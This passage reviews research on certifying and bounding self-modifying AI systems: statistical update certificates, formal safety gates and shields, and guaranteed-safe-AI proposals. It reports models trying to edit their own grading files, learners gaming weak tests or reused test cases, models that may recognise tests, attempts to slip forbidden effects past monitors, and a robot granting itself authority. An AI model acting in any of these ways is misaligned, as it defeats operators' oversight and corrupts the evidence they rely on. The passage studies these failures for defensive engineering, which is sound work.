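5. It records the outcome and the share spent, even if the attempt failed or was interrupted, and generates the next proposals from the version now in service.

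Let U be a version's expected score on a fixed distribution of test cases. A *false commitment* occurs when the system installs a candidate whose U is no higher than the current version's. The theorem assumes that the k-th test has at most an α(k) chance of passing such a candidate, given everything that happened beforehand, and that the α(k) sum to at most δ. The chance that the system ever makes a false commitment is then at most δ. If the definition of U also stays the same throughout, and the system installs exactly what it tested, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that the installed version's U never falls.

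The phrase "given everything that happened beforehand" lets the learner adapt to earlier results. It also makes freezing essential. A certificate for a trained version does not cover the method that trained it, so the shop robot would have to learn in a copy and work with the last version that passed.

The learner must also be unable to alter the evaluator, the access to test data, the test's code or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues call these parts the protected verification layer. The machine can rewrite itself, but any change to this layer needs a separate argument. The guarantee concerns average scores and does not limit rare disasters. A new grip that prevented three breakages in every 100 jobs could earn a certificate even if it pulled down a shelf once in 10,000 jobs.

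#### What the experiments found

One simulation adjusted the settings of a program that estimates areas under 36 curves. The experimenters ran it 2,000 times with 40 proposals each. When the system adopted anything that looked better on eight sample cases, 76.5 per cent of runs made at least one false commitment. With certificates, none did, and the final score rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the runs needed about nine times as many evaluations. A separate 5 per cent test for each change, with no shared budget, also led to no false commitments and used slightly fewer evaluations. When the experimenters required more accurate estimates, even the eight-case screening led to no false commitments, so the extra testing gained nothing.

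In a second simulation, which used invented changes of known effect, the shared budget did reduce errors. False commitments occurred in 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent for separate tests. Even the rate for separate tests is far below what 40 tests at 5 per cent could produce. The simulation's settings imply that only about four zero-effect candidates per run passed the initial screening, and the observed errors imply that the test approved each of these with a probability of about 1 per cent. The figure of 99.4 per cent for 100 changes is therefore a worst case. Nearly all the errors that the shared budget prevented were harmless, because the changes had no effect.

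The only certified example with a real learner consists of two attempted changes. The experimenters trained a network to sort pictures into 100 classes, then trained copies of it further at different learning rates. On 25,000 randomly drawn test pictures, the selected copy was right on 3,941 that the original got wrong, and the original was right on 954 that the copy got wrong, so the system installed the copy. The next candidate, trained from that copy, had scored 0.4 percentage points higher on development data. On the test draw, only the candidate was right on 401 pictures and only the installed version was right on 405, so the system refused the candidate.

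This shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts are too few to establish its error rate over a long life. The original October 2025 preprint reported more learning results, including a run of 40 proposals with two adopted changes. The revised text no longer treats these results as certified. Wu and colleagues recalculated the bound for one of the two adopted changes under plausible assumptions and found that it did not support approval.

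### Certificates for self-evolving agents

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this procedure for an agent that repairs software. The language model stays frozen, but the agent changes its *harness* (the instructions, tools and limits around the model) and learns which of several strategy hints to use.

To change the harness, the model proposes an edit to one of three settings, such as the number of steps the agent may take. The system runs the agent with and without the edit on the same tasks, using the same random seeds, and gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1. It then calculates:

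bound = L(k) − ε · W

L(k) is the lower end of an anytime-valid confidence interval for the average gain in reward. The interval for the k-th test uses a share of a total budget of 0.05, and that share shrinks as k grows. W is the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, measured the same way as the data shift in the theorem on performative prediction. ε is the assumed strength of the feedback, set to 0.1. The system accepts the edit if the bound is at least −0.02.

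The term ε · W is meant to allow for shifts in the data caused by the agent's use. An edited agent may act differently and so meet different situations from those in the test, which could make the measured gain too optimistic. The system deducts more when an edit changes the rewards more. If the unedited agent's results have been drifting from round to round, the system also subtracts the half-width of the confidence interval a second time.

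This correction depends on ε, which nobody has measured. Sengupta treats it as a setting and accepts that no available method can provide a guaranteed estimate of it during operation. W is also imperfect because it compares rewards on the test tasks, while the concern is how the tasks themselves will change. An edit that left the distribution of rewards unchanged would get no deduction, even if it later led users to send the agent much harder work.

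If the correction is large enough and the other assumptions hold, the certificates would limit to 5 per cent the chance that even one accepted edit lowers the average reward by more than 0.02. Sengupta does not prove this for the complete system. The statistical components have published proofs, but it is still only a conjecture that they are safe when combined in an agent that generates its own data.

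The experiments do not test that conjecture, because Sengupta switched off the harness-edit gate in the full system. He did so because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, while everything else together took about seven. Without the gate, the full system with GPT-5.5 solved 34 of 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 29 when the learning algorithms were disabled.

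When the gate ran alone, it accepted no edits, so the run was in effect a repeat of the one that solved 29 tasks. Yet it solved 36, the most of any configuration. The two runs differed by seven tasks, more than the five that Sengupta attributes to the full system.

It isn't surprising that the gate accepted nothing. Under Sengupta's formula and default settings, even a first comparison that used all 52 tasks would need to show an average gain of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the gate to accept the edit. Accepting an edit with an average gain of 0.1 would take about 1,000 tasks.

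### Validating an agent's own rules

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs fewer resources and accepts many more changes. When an agent's work stalls or gets worse, the paper's system notifies the agent, which writes itself a rule, such as verifying a file's path before deleting anything. The rule applies provisionally while a gate outside the agent's control tests it.

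The gate replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two in which it did something well, with the rule in force. An evaluation service, which relies largely on language models as judges, scores each session for task completion, coherence and correct use of tools. Operators can add a direct check of the outcome, which then takes priority. The rule becomes permanent if it improves the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one failed session and no score in any replayed session drops by 0.05 or more.

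This procedure has no controlled error rate, so it does not produce a statistical certificate. The agent behaves differently from run to run, and five sessions are too few to separate a small effect from chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often the gate would reach the same decision twice.

When replay is impossible, the gate checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the original problem becomes less frequent. Without earlier data, it sets the problem's earlier rate to 100% of sessions, so one session without the problem is enough to keep the rule. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was never available, the gate approved all 70 rules the agents proposed.

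Where replay was available, the gate rejected 383 rules on replay evidence, and 211 of them (55 per cent) had fixed the original problem but made something else worse. A gate that checked only the original problem would have kept all 211. The actual gate probably missed other harms, because each test used at most two protected sessions.

The experimenters also compared agents with and without the whole system in 16 pairs of runs, covering four models and three benchmarks. The average task score was higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically clear on their own. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. These results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they do not show how much the gate contributed, because the experiment did not include agents that kept every rule they wrote. The system cost 1.72 times as much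 to run and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

### Where the circle returns

With a certificate, assurance depends on the test instead of the trust estimate. If learning can influence the test, or if the test measures the wrong thing, the test can be as unreliable as the trust estimate it replaced.

#### Graders that learn or favour the learner

In Sengupta's live runs, the agent was rewarded using tests that a language model had written from the bug report. The benchmark's own tests were used only to measure the final result. The system accepts a generated test only if the unrepaired code fails it, which removes some bad tests, but Sengupta notes that a wrong repair can still pass. An edit that made the agent better at passing weak tests, but no better at repairing bugs, could therefore earn a valid certificate, so the certificate's value depends on how well outside ground truth supports the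 scores.

Sengupta's system also has a preference model that ranks the strategy hints and learns from the agent's own results. A separate gate compares each updated version of this model with a frozen reference and blocks the update only if there is strong statistical evidence that the model has drifted too far, which reverses the burden of proof. The error budget limits false alarms but not missed drift. As each test's share of the budget shrinks, it takes more evidence to block an update, so the gate becomes more permissive over time. The reference ranked all hints equally because Sengupta had no human preferences to use.

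A frozen grader can be biased too. While developing their system, Tayebati and colleagues found that the judges penalised agents for consulting the system's own tools. In a sample of the judges' explanations, the judges blamed these harmless calls 14 per cent of the time, and 31 scores were wrongly zero. After they reworded the judges' instructions, the rate fell to 0.17 per cent and the number of wrong zeros to one. A gate that relied on the original scores might have favoured rules that led agents to consult the rules less often.

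#### Test cases used again

Each approval or refusal reveals something about the test cases, and a learner that receives enough of them can fit the cases without getting better at the job. Suppose 1,000 versions of a program guess at random on the same 400 yes-or-no questions. Each version will be right half the time on average, but the best will score about 58 per cent. If the operator selects that version and confirms its ability on the same questions, it will score 58 per cent again.

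New cases drawn after the candidate is frozen avoid this, but they are expensive. Wu and colleagues instead drew a new random sample for each attempt from a fixed pool of 49,968 pictures. They prove that the test remains valid even if pictures recur, as long as the claim is about average accuracy on that pool. But over many attempts, a learner could adapt to the pool. Its certificates would still be correct, but they would no longer indicate that it had improved on other pictures.

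Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2015, the *reusable holdout*. The learner can query the reserved data only through a filter, which returns the result from the training data unless the training and reserved results differ noticeably. If they do, it returns the reserved result with random noise added. This limits how much each answer reveals about the reserved data, so the same data can support many more questions, though not an unlimited number.

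#### Conditions unlike the test

The theorem compares versions on one fixed distribution of cases, so a certificate may no longer hold after a change of glass supplier. Wu and colleagues warn that starting a new budget for each period does not solve this. The theorem also assumes that a frozen version behaves the same in service as in the test, which may not be true of a model that can recognise tests.

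#### Small harms that add up

Sengupta's gate accepts an edit if the bound on its gain is at least −0.02. Ten accepted edits could therefore reduce the average reward by 0.2 even if every certificate were correct. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with studying this kind of decline, called "bio-creep", in 2021 for repeatedly updated medical software. Requiring strict improvement prevents it for the certified score. An operator who has to allow some tolerance can also compare each candidate with a fixed early version to track the total loss.

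Changes that pass a test individually may still interfere with one another. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna were ahead of the unmodified agent by an average of 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks. By the last quarter they were behind by 0.016, and the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted or crowded out other information.

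Their system retests the whole set of rules, but only on recorded failures, and it checks for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could easily miss a small decline spread over many tasks. The evidence for the decline is modest. The p-value was 0.022, but the experimenters examined five configurations for such a trend, and five independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 10 per cent of the time.

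### Real improvements refused

A good change needs more evidence when its test gets a smaller share of the budget. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would approve a real improvement that wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with the old version, using at most 512 comparisons per attempt. They also calculated the best result any test could achieve under the same limits. Their levels follow a slightly different formula, 0.05/(k(k + 1)), and also add up to 0.05.

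| Attempt | Level of the test | Chance that their test approves | Best possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but by the fortieth attempt no test could approve this improvement more than 4 per cent of the time. The same effect appeared in the simulated runs. When the largest available improvements were of this size, the proposer offered nearly 18 improvements per run on average, of which the system with a shared budget adopted 0.32 and separate 5 per cent tests adopted 1.30. When errors were harmless, as in that simulation, the stricter rule lost more by rejecting improvements than it gained by preventing errors.

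The stricter levels are much less of a problem if later attempts can use more data. For the same improvement, using the levels based on 1/k², a simple test needs at most about 2,300 comparisons to have a 90 per cent chance of approving it on the first attempt. The tenth attempt needs about 3,800 and the hundredth about 5,200. The hundredth test's level is a ten-thousandth of the first's, but it needs only a little more than twice as many comparisons, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

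Wu and colleagues prove that, for comparisons that end in a win or a loss, a system with a fixed lifetime error budget and a cap on the evidence per attempt will adopt only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. Their bound on that number is far too large to help predict when the last change will come. An operator could start a new budget of 5 per cent every year to keep improvements coming, but the limit would then apply to each year separately. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one wrong approval could reach 64 per cent if the years were independent.

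## Formal verification of a fixed boundary

A learner that changes every day needs new statistical evidence every day, or its certificates lapse. Engineers can instead leave the learner unverified and put a small fixed program, the *gate*, between it and everything it can affect. They then prove that the gate permits only certain effects, whatever the learner proposes. One proof is enough because the gate stays the same when the learner changes.

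*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input. It works best on small programs. Bensalem and colleagues note that traditional methods struggle with software of several thousand lines, while modern neural networks have millions or billions of neurons. A gate can be short enough to verify even if the learner behind it is too large.

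### The invariant

Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and S the set of states that count as safe. The learner, with parameters θ, proposes the action π(s; θ). The gate G passes that action or replaces it, and f gives the state that follows. Engineers try to prove that:

for every θ, if s is in S, then f(s, G(s, π(s; θ))) is also in S

If the robot starts in S, it is still in S after one step, and therefore after every later step. The parameters appear only in the proposal, and the proof covers every possible proposal, so it holds for badly trained policies and for policies that training has not yet produced. The gate needs at least one action, called the *fallback*, that always keeps the robot in S.

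Suppose the shop mounts its robot arm on a wheeled base. The brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, so from a speed of v it stops within v²/4 metres. A state is safe if this stopping distance is no more than the clear distance d to the nearest shelf:

v²/4 ≤ d

This amounts to a speed limit that depends on the space ahead. It is 2 metres per second with 1 metre clear, and 1 metre per second with 25 centimetres clear.

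The policy proposes an acceleration ten times a second. The gate calculates where the robot would be a tenth of a second later and passes the proposal only if that state is safe. Otherwise it applies the brakes. The table shows the gate's decisions when the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second with 0.70 metres clear.

| Proposal | Speed after 0.1 s | Clear distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
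|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up by 1 m/s² | 1.6 m/s | 0.545 m | 0.640 m | Brake instead |
| Keep the same speed | 1.5 m/s | 0.550 m | 0.563 m | Brake instead |
| Slow down by 1 m/s² | 1.4 m/s | 0.555 m | 0.490 m | Allow |

When the gate prevents the robot from keeping its speed, the robot can still stop in time, but a tenth of a second later it could not.

The remaining step is to prove that braking always stops the robot in time. Braking for t seconds covers vt − t² metres, so the clear distance becomes d − vt + t². The speed falls to v − 2t, so the stopping distance becomes (v − 2t)²/4, or v²/4 − vt + t². Both distances shrink by the same amount, so if the robot could stop in time before, it still can. If it comes to rest before t seconds have passed, it has travelled v²/4 metres, which is no more than d. The robot will therefore not hit a shelf, even if its policy learns to propose full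 acceleration at every step.

### From Simplex to shielding

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this kind of design, known as the *Simplex architecture*, in a 2001 paper. In a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, Crenshaw (2008) calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any. A simple check then shows whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The combined system always sorts correctly, even if the unverified component is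 a person sorting by hand.

It is often impossible to tell in this way whether a command to an aircraft or a robot is correct. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test, rejecting any command that might take the system outside the region where it remains stable. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under its normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

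*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to machines that learn by trial and error. Designers supply a precise rule and a rough model of the environment. A program then solves a game between the controller and the environment, finding the states from which the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever moves the model allows the environment to make. From this it builds a *shield* that permits only actions leading to such states.

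Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. A learner controls the inlet valve to save energy, and must wait three seconds after opening or closing it before changing it again. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the learner can close it, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The program computed this limit from the rule and the model by solving a game with 602 states.

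A shield has to stay in place after training. In one version of the design, the shield replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe action, and the learner credits its own proposal with the safe action's reward. Training then does not discourage unsafe proposals. A clean record under a shield is therefore poor evidence of how the policy would behave without one, and a trust score based only on executed actions could be high for a policy that often proposes unsafe actions.

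Later work has made shields easier to build and extended them to harder conditions. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites designs for multiple agents, partly hidden states and environments with initially unknown dynamics.

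### A frozen boundary for software agents

A speed limit needs only two measurements, but a software agent can write files, run programs and send data in countless ways. *Governed Individuation*, by Qin and colleagues, attempts to bound such an agent with a frozen gate that checks every action against a ceiling.

The operator first writes a *commitment*, which states the agent's purpose, what it must never do and the most authority it may have. A program computes a *digest* of the commitment, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters the text. Anyone can recompute the digest when the agent starts to confirm that the same rules are in force. The commitment excludes the agent's parameters, memory and skills, so these can change without affecting the digest. A digest of the parameters would be out of date after the first update.

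The gate classifies each action by its effect rather than its name. If the shop's agent proposes an action called "tidy records" that would delete the breakage log, the gate classifies it as a change to the log. The gate also checks for effects that arise only when actions are combined. Reading a password and sending a message may each be acceptable, but a program that does both could leak the password, so the gate counts the flow of protected data to the outside as a separate effect. Qin and colleagues prove that an agent can add new skills indefinitely without exceeding its ceiling, provided that the check on every combination covers the effects of the parts and of any interaction between them.

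The agent may reduce its own authority at any time. Only the operator can increase it, by signing a new commitment with a cryptographic key, which also changes the digest. Any change that grants something new requires this signature, even if it also takes something else away.

#### What the experiments tested

The experimenters built five versions of their agent. One had no gate, one had a written policy in its instructions, and three had the gate. Of those three, one kept no memory of past refusals and the other two kept different kinds of memory. The published results on the hardest programming tasks compare only the version with no gate to one with a gate, so they do not show how much better a gate is than a written policy.

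Two small open language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, had to repair faulty code while the experimenters kept telling them that their work was failing. Without the gate, each model tried to edit the file that graded it in all 12 runs of its hardest task. Across all tasks, the rates were 27 per cent for Mistral and 31 per cent for Qwen. None of these edits produced a passing result. With the gate, no forbidden edit took effect.

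Qin and colleagues say that this zero follows from the construction and is not an estimate. The same monitor defined which edits were forbidden and told the gate which ones to block, so the experiment could not have revealed an effect that the monitor missed. A separate test was more informative. The experimenters made 32 attempts to get forbidden effects past four monitors of increasing depth:

| What the monitor examines | Forbidden effects it let through |
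|---|---|
| The action's name or stated purpose | 75% |
| Particular words in the action | 50% |
| The action's target, worked out in advance | 25% |
| What the program actually touches as it runs | 0% |

This is good evidence that names are a poor basis for permissions. The deepest monitor's perfect score is weaker evidence that it is sound. The 32 attempts applied eight methods to four kinds of effect, and each monitor performed identically on all four kinds, so the test is closer to eight trials than to 32. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the suite includes a family of attacks that had defeated the earlier monitors before the deepest one existed. The perfect score therefore shows that the deepest monitor closed known gaps, but an attacker could still get through a single unknown one.

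#### Teaching the agent the rule

*Governable Individuals* extends the design to robots that keep learning, and uses the same experiments to test whether an agent could learn its boundary. If it could, the gate might be unnecessary.

The experimenters gave each agent a record of its refused actions and asked it to write a general rule, which it then consulted on new tasks. Forbidden proposals fell from 34 per cent to zero for Mistral, from 43 to 26 per cent for Qwen, and from 55 to 43 per cent for a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini. With only seven new tasks per model, none of these reductions was statistically significant. When the experimenters mixed up the records so that the reasons for refusal no longer matched the tasks, the resulting rules worked just as well for Mistral and better for the other two. The agents had apparently become more cautious in general, without learning the particular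 rule behind the refusals.

Another test included harmless actions that resembled forbidden ones. Mistral's own rule reduced its violations from 86 to 11 per cent, but also made the model avoid 26 per cent of the harmless actions. A general instruction to be cautious caused no such mistakes.

The experimenters repeated this test with two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither committed a violation or avoided a harmless action, whether given the rule, other instructions or none at all. *Governable Individuals* therefore calls the rule "causally inert" on these tasks. But the models made no mistakes without the rule, so the test could not have shown an improvement, and the rule might still help on harder tasks. An operator cannot treat good behaviour as evidence that a taught rule is working, since these models behaved just as well without it.

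A behavioural test also could not tell the two models apart. Both chose the approved answer to all 24 multiple-choice questions about proper conduct, but that answer was always the first option, so a program that always picked it would also have scored full marks. The test would not detect a supplier replacing one model with the other. Qin and colleagues therefore tie the agent's identity to the signed commitment and use behavioural tests only as an extra check for drift.

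### What the proof assumes

The invariant depends on five assumptions, and the wheeled robot shows what happens when each one fails.

The first is *complete mediation*, meaning that every action passes through the gate. If a maintenance app can drive the wheels directly, anyone or anything that uses the app can bypass the speed limit. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proves complete mediation for a robot control system, but the proof assumes a design in which commands can reach the robot by only one route. Engineers still have to confirm that the real machine has no other route.

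A gate that sees every action can still make wrong decisions, so the second assumption is a *sound effect verifier*. In simulations for *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the system stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. Every executed action in its logs had passed both checks, so the checks must have approved the unauthorised actions that got through. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no program can correctly determine for every other program whether it will have a given effect. A sound verifier must therefore refuse some harmless programs. *Governable Individuals* recommends giving agents a restricted set of actions whose effects a monitor can follow, which makes the verifier's task easier but limits what the agent can do.

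The third assumption is that the *model of the world is correct*. Suppose a spill halves the robot's braking power while it is moving at 1.5 metres per second with 0.57 metres clear. The gate classifies this state as safe, but the robot will hit the shelf at about 1.1 metres per second. It could also hit a person who steps in front of it, because the model includes only stationary shelves. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues has the same limit. In their game, the controller wins automatically once the environment does something the model rules out, so the proof guarantees nothing after that point. The model should also include delays, because the robot travels 30 centimetres if the gate responds 0.2 seconds late.

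The gate also needs *accurate readings of the state*. If its sensor overstates the clear distance by 0.3 metres, the robot can hit a shelf just as hard on a dry floor. If the error is known never to exceed 0.3 metres, the gate can subtract that amount from every reading. If someone deliberately corrupts readings, the gate needs enough trustworthy sensors to determine the true state without those readings.

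Finally, the learner must not be able to change the gate, which requires a *protected update path*. This assumption can fail without any attack. Suppose engineers let the gate estimate braking power from the robot's recent stops. After months on dry floors the estimate may rise, and the gate will then allow speeds that are unsafe on a wet floor. The gate is then a learner itself, and its accuracy depends on the data the robot happens to produce. Shields that learn their model of an unknown environment carry the same risk.

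### Who signs for more authority

Every boundary will eventually need to change, for example because the shop fits better brakes or decides that the arm is ready to handle glass. In *Governed Individuation*, the operator then signs a new commitment. The cryptography can show who signed and what the new limits are, but not whether the operator had good reason to sign.

Suppose the manager signs because the arm's trust score has been above 0.95 for three months. If the arm has learned to get good readings from a faulty breakage sensor, the score is high for the wrong reason, and the manager has given the arm more authority on that basis. The gate will enforce the new boundary perfectly, but the circularity is now in the manager's decision to sign, which the proof does not cover. Sato's Progressive Trust draft is vulnerable to this problem because its scores produce the recommendation that a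 human approves. A hand count of breakages, or a certificate based on outcomes that the arm cannot falsify, would be better grounds for signing.

A trust score is much less dangerous if it can only reduce authority. When the score is wrong, the arm may lose permissions it deserves or keep ones it should lose, but it never gains new ones. Mistaken reductions make the arm less useful, but the outer boundary still holds. Each one also needs a signature to reverse, which adds to the operator's work.

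*Governable Individuals* warns that signing can become a ritual if requests come too often. An evaluation in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) suggests how quickly this could happen. In their system, a read-only verifier decides whether to accept an agent's claim that a task is finished, and it refuses unclear cases. They also ran an advisory checker whose verdicts had no effect. It would have blocked 518 cases, only two of them correctly. A manager who had to review all 518 would soon learn to approve them without looking. Nguyen and Tran kept the checker advisory and claim no safety guarantee for the system.

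Qin and colleagues suggest lighter approval for routine changes within limits set in advance, which would leave more time for unusual ones. They list who governs the operator as an open question. They also point out that the original boundary may be too tight for the agent to do its job, or so loose that the agent rarely needs a signature.

Small lessons can also add up to an unrecognised request for authority. *Governable Individuals* gives the example of a robot that learns to grip lower because a glass shelf flexes, which is ordinary learning. If the robot later generalises this into a rule that it may exceed its grip limit when uncertain, it has tried to give itself new authority. A gate that checks grip force will stop it from exceeding the limit, but a gate that checks only whether it may touch glass will not.

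### Proofs about more than a gate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research programme that aims to prove much more, using three components. A *world model* describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. As with a gate, the AI system itself can remain a black box.

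They argue that testing alone cannot provide the confidence society expects in aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

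An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. A proof can also take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least:

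(1 − ε)ⁿ

This reply is fair, but the resulting guarantee may be weak. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and only 37 per cent for 10,000. For human behaviour, which is especially hard to predict, they suggest that the model list everything people might do without assigning probabilities. That would protect a customer who steps in front of the robot, but the robot may hardly be able to move in a busy shop if it must allow for every possible step.

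#### Properties that nobody can specify

The specification is a harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every context. Level 3 covers hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to state, such as the robot's speed limit. The list of forbidden effects in *Governed Individuation*, published two years after their paper, also belongs there.

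Many important properties are much harder to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which nobody has. They note that a rule against lying raises similar difficulties. Bensalem and colleagues argue that many desirable properties of learned components have no formal specification, and that some conflict with one another.

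Good judgement may be harder still. The arm should throw away a bottle only if it is cracked, so a rule about permitted effects needs a way to tell which bottles are cracked. Designers can use a measurable substitute, such as a limit on how many bottles the arm throws away, but a proof then covers only the substitute. At level 4 of the scale, a learned component defines a concept such as "cracked" or "harmful" in a formal rule. The proof then depends on that component being right, and if the component continues to learn, it can degrade like any other learned monitor.

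Formal proofs can still cover speed, force or access to files, where a usable specification exists. Extending them to honesty or judgement would take more than stronger verification tools, because someone would first have to write down what to verify.

### Limited authority and good learning

A gate can limit what a learner does without making it any better at its job, just as a robot can satisfy the speed limit by never moving. On the hardest tasks in *Governed Individuation*, neither the gated nor the ungated agents produced a correct repair in any of 12 runs. On a task that Qwen could manage, the gated agent succeeded in all 12 runs and the ungated one in nine, so blocking a shortcut may sometimes help. But an agent can still make mistakes in the ordinary code it is allowed to edit.

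A gate cannot simply enforce good work, as the shop's target of a long-run breakage rate below 5 per cent shows. Alshiekh and colleagues build shields for *safety specifications*, rules whose every violation becomes final at some definite moment, such as a rule against collisions. Missing the breakage target never becomes final in this way, because enough careful months could bring the average back down after any number of bad ones. No single action breaks the rule, so the gate has no action to block.

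The shop could adopt a stricter rule that a gate can enforce, such as stopping the arm after the fourth breakage in any 100 jobs until someone inspects it. If breakages are counted correctly, this would limit the damage however badly the arm had learned and however high its trust score was. But if the arm had become careless, the rule would stop it, and the shop would have to restock the shelves without it.
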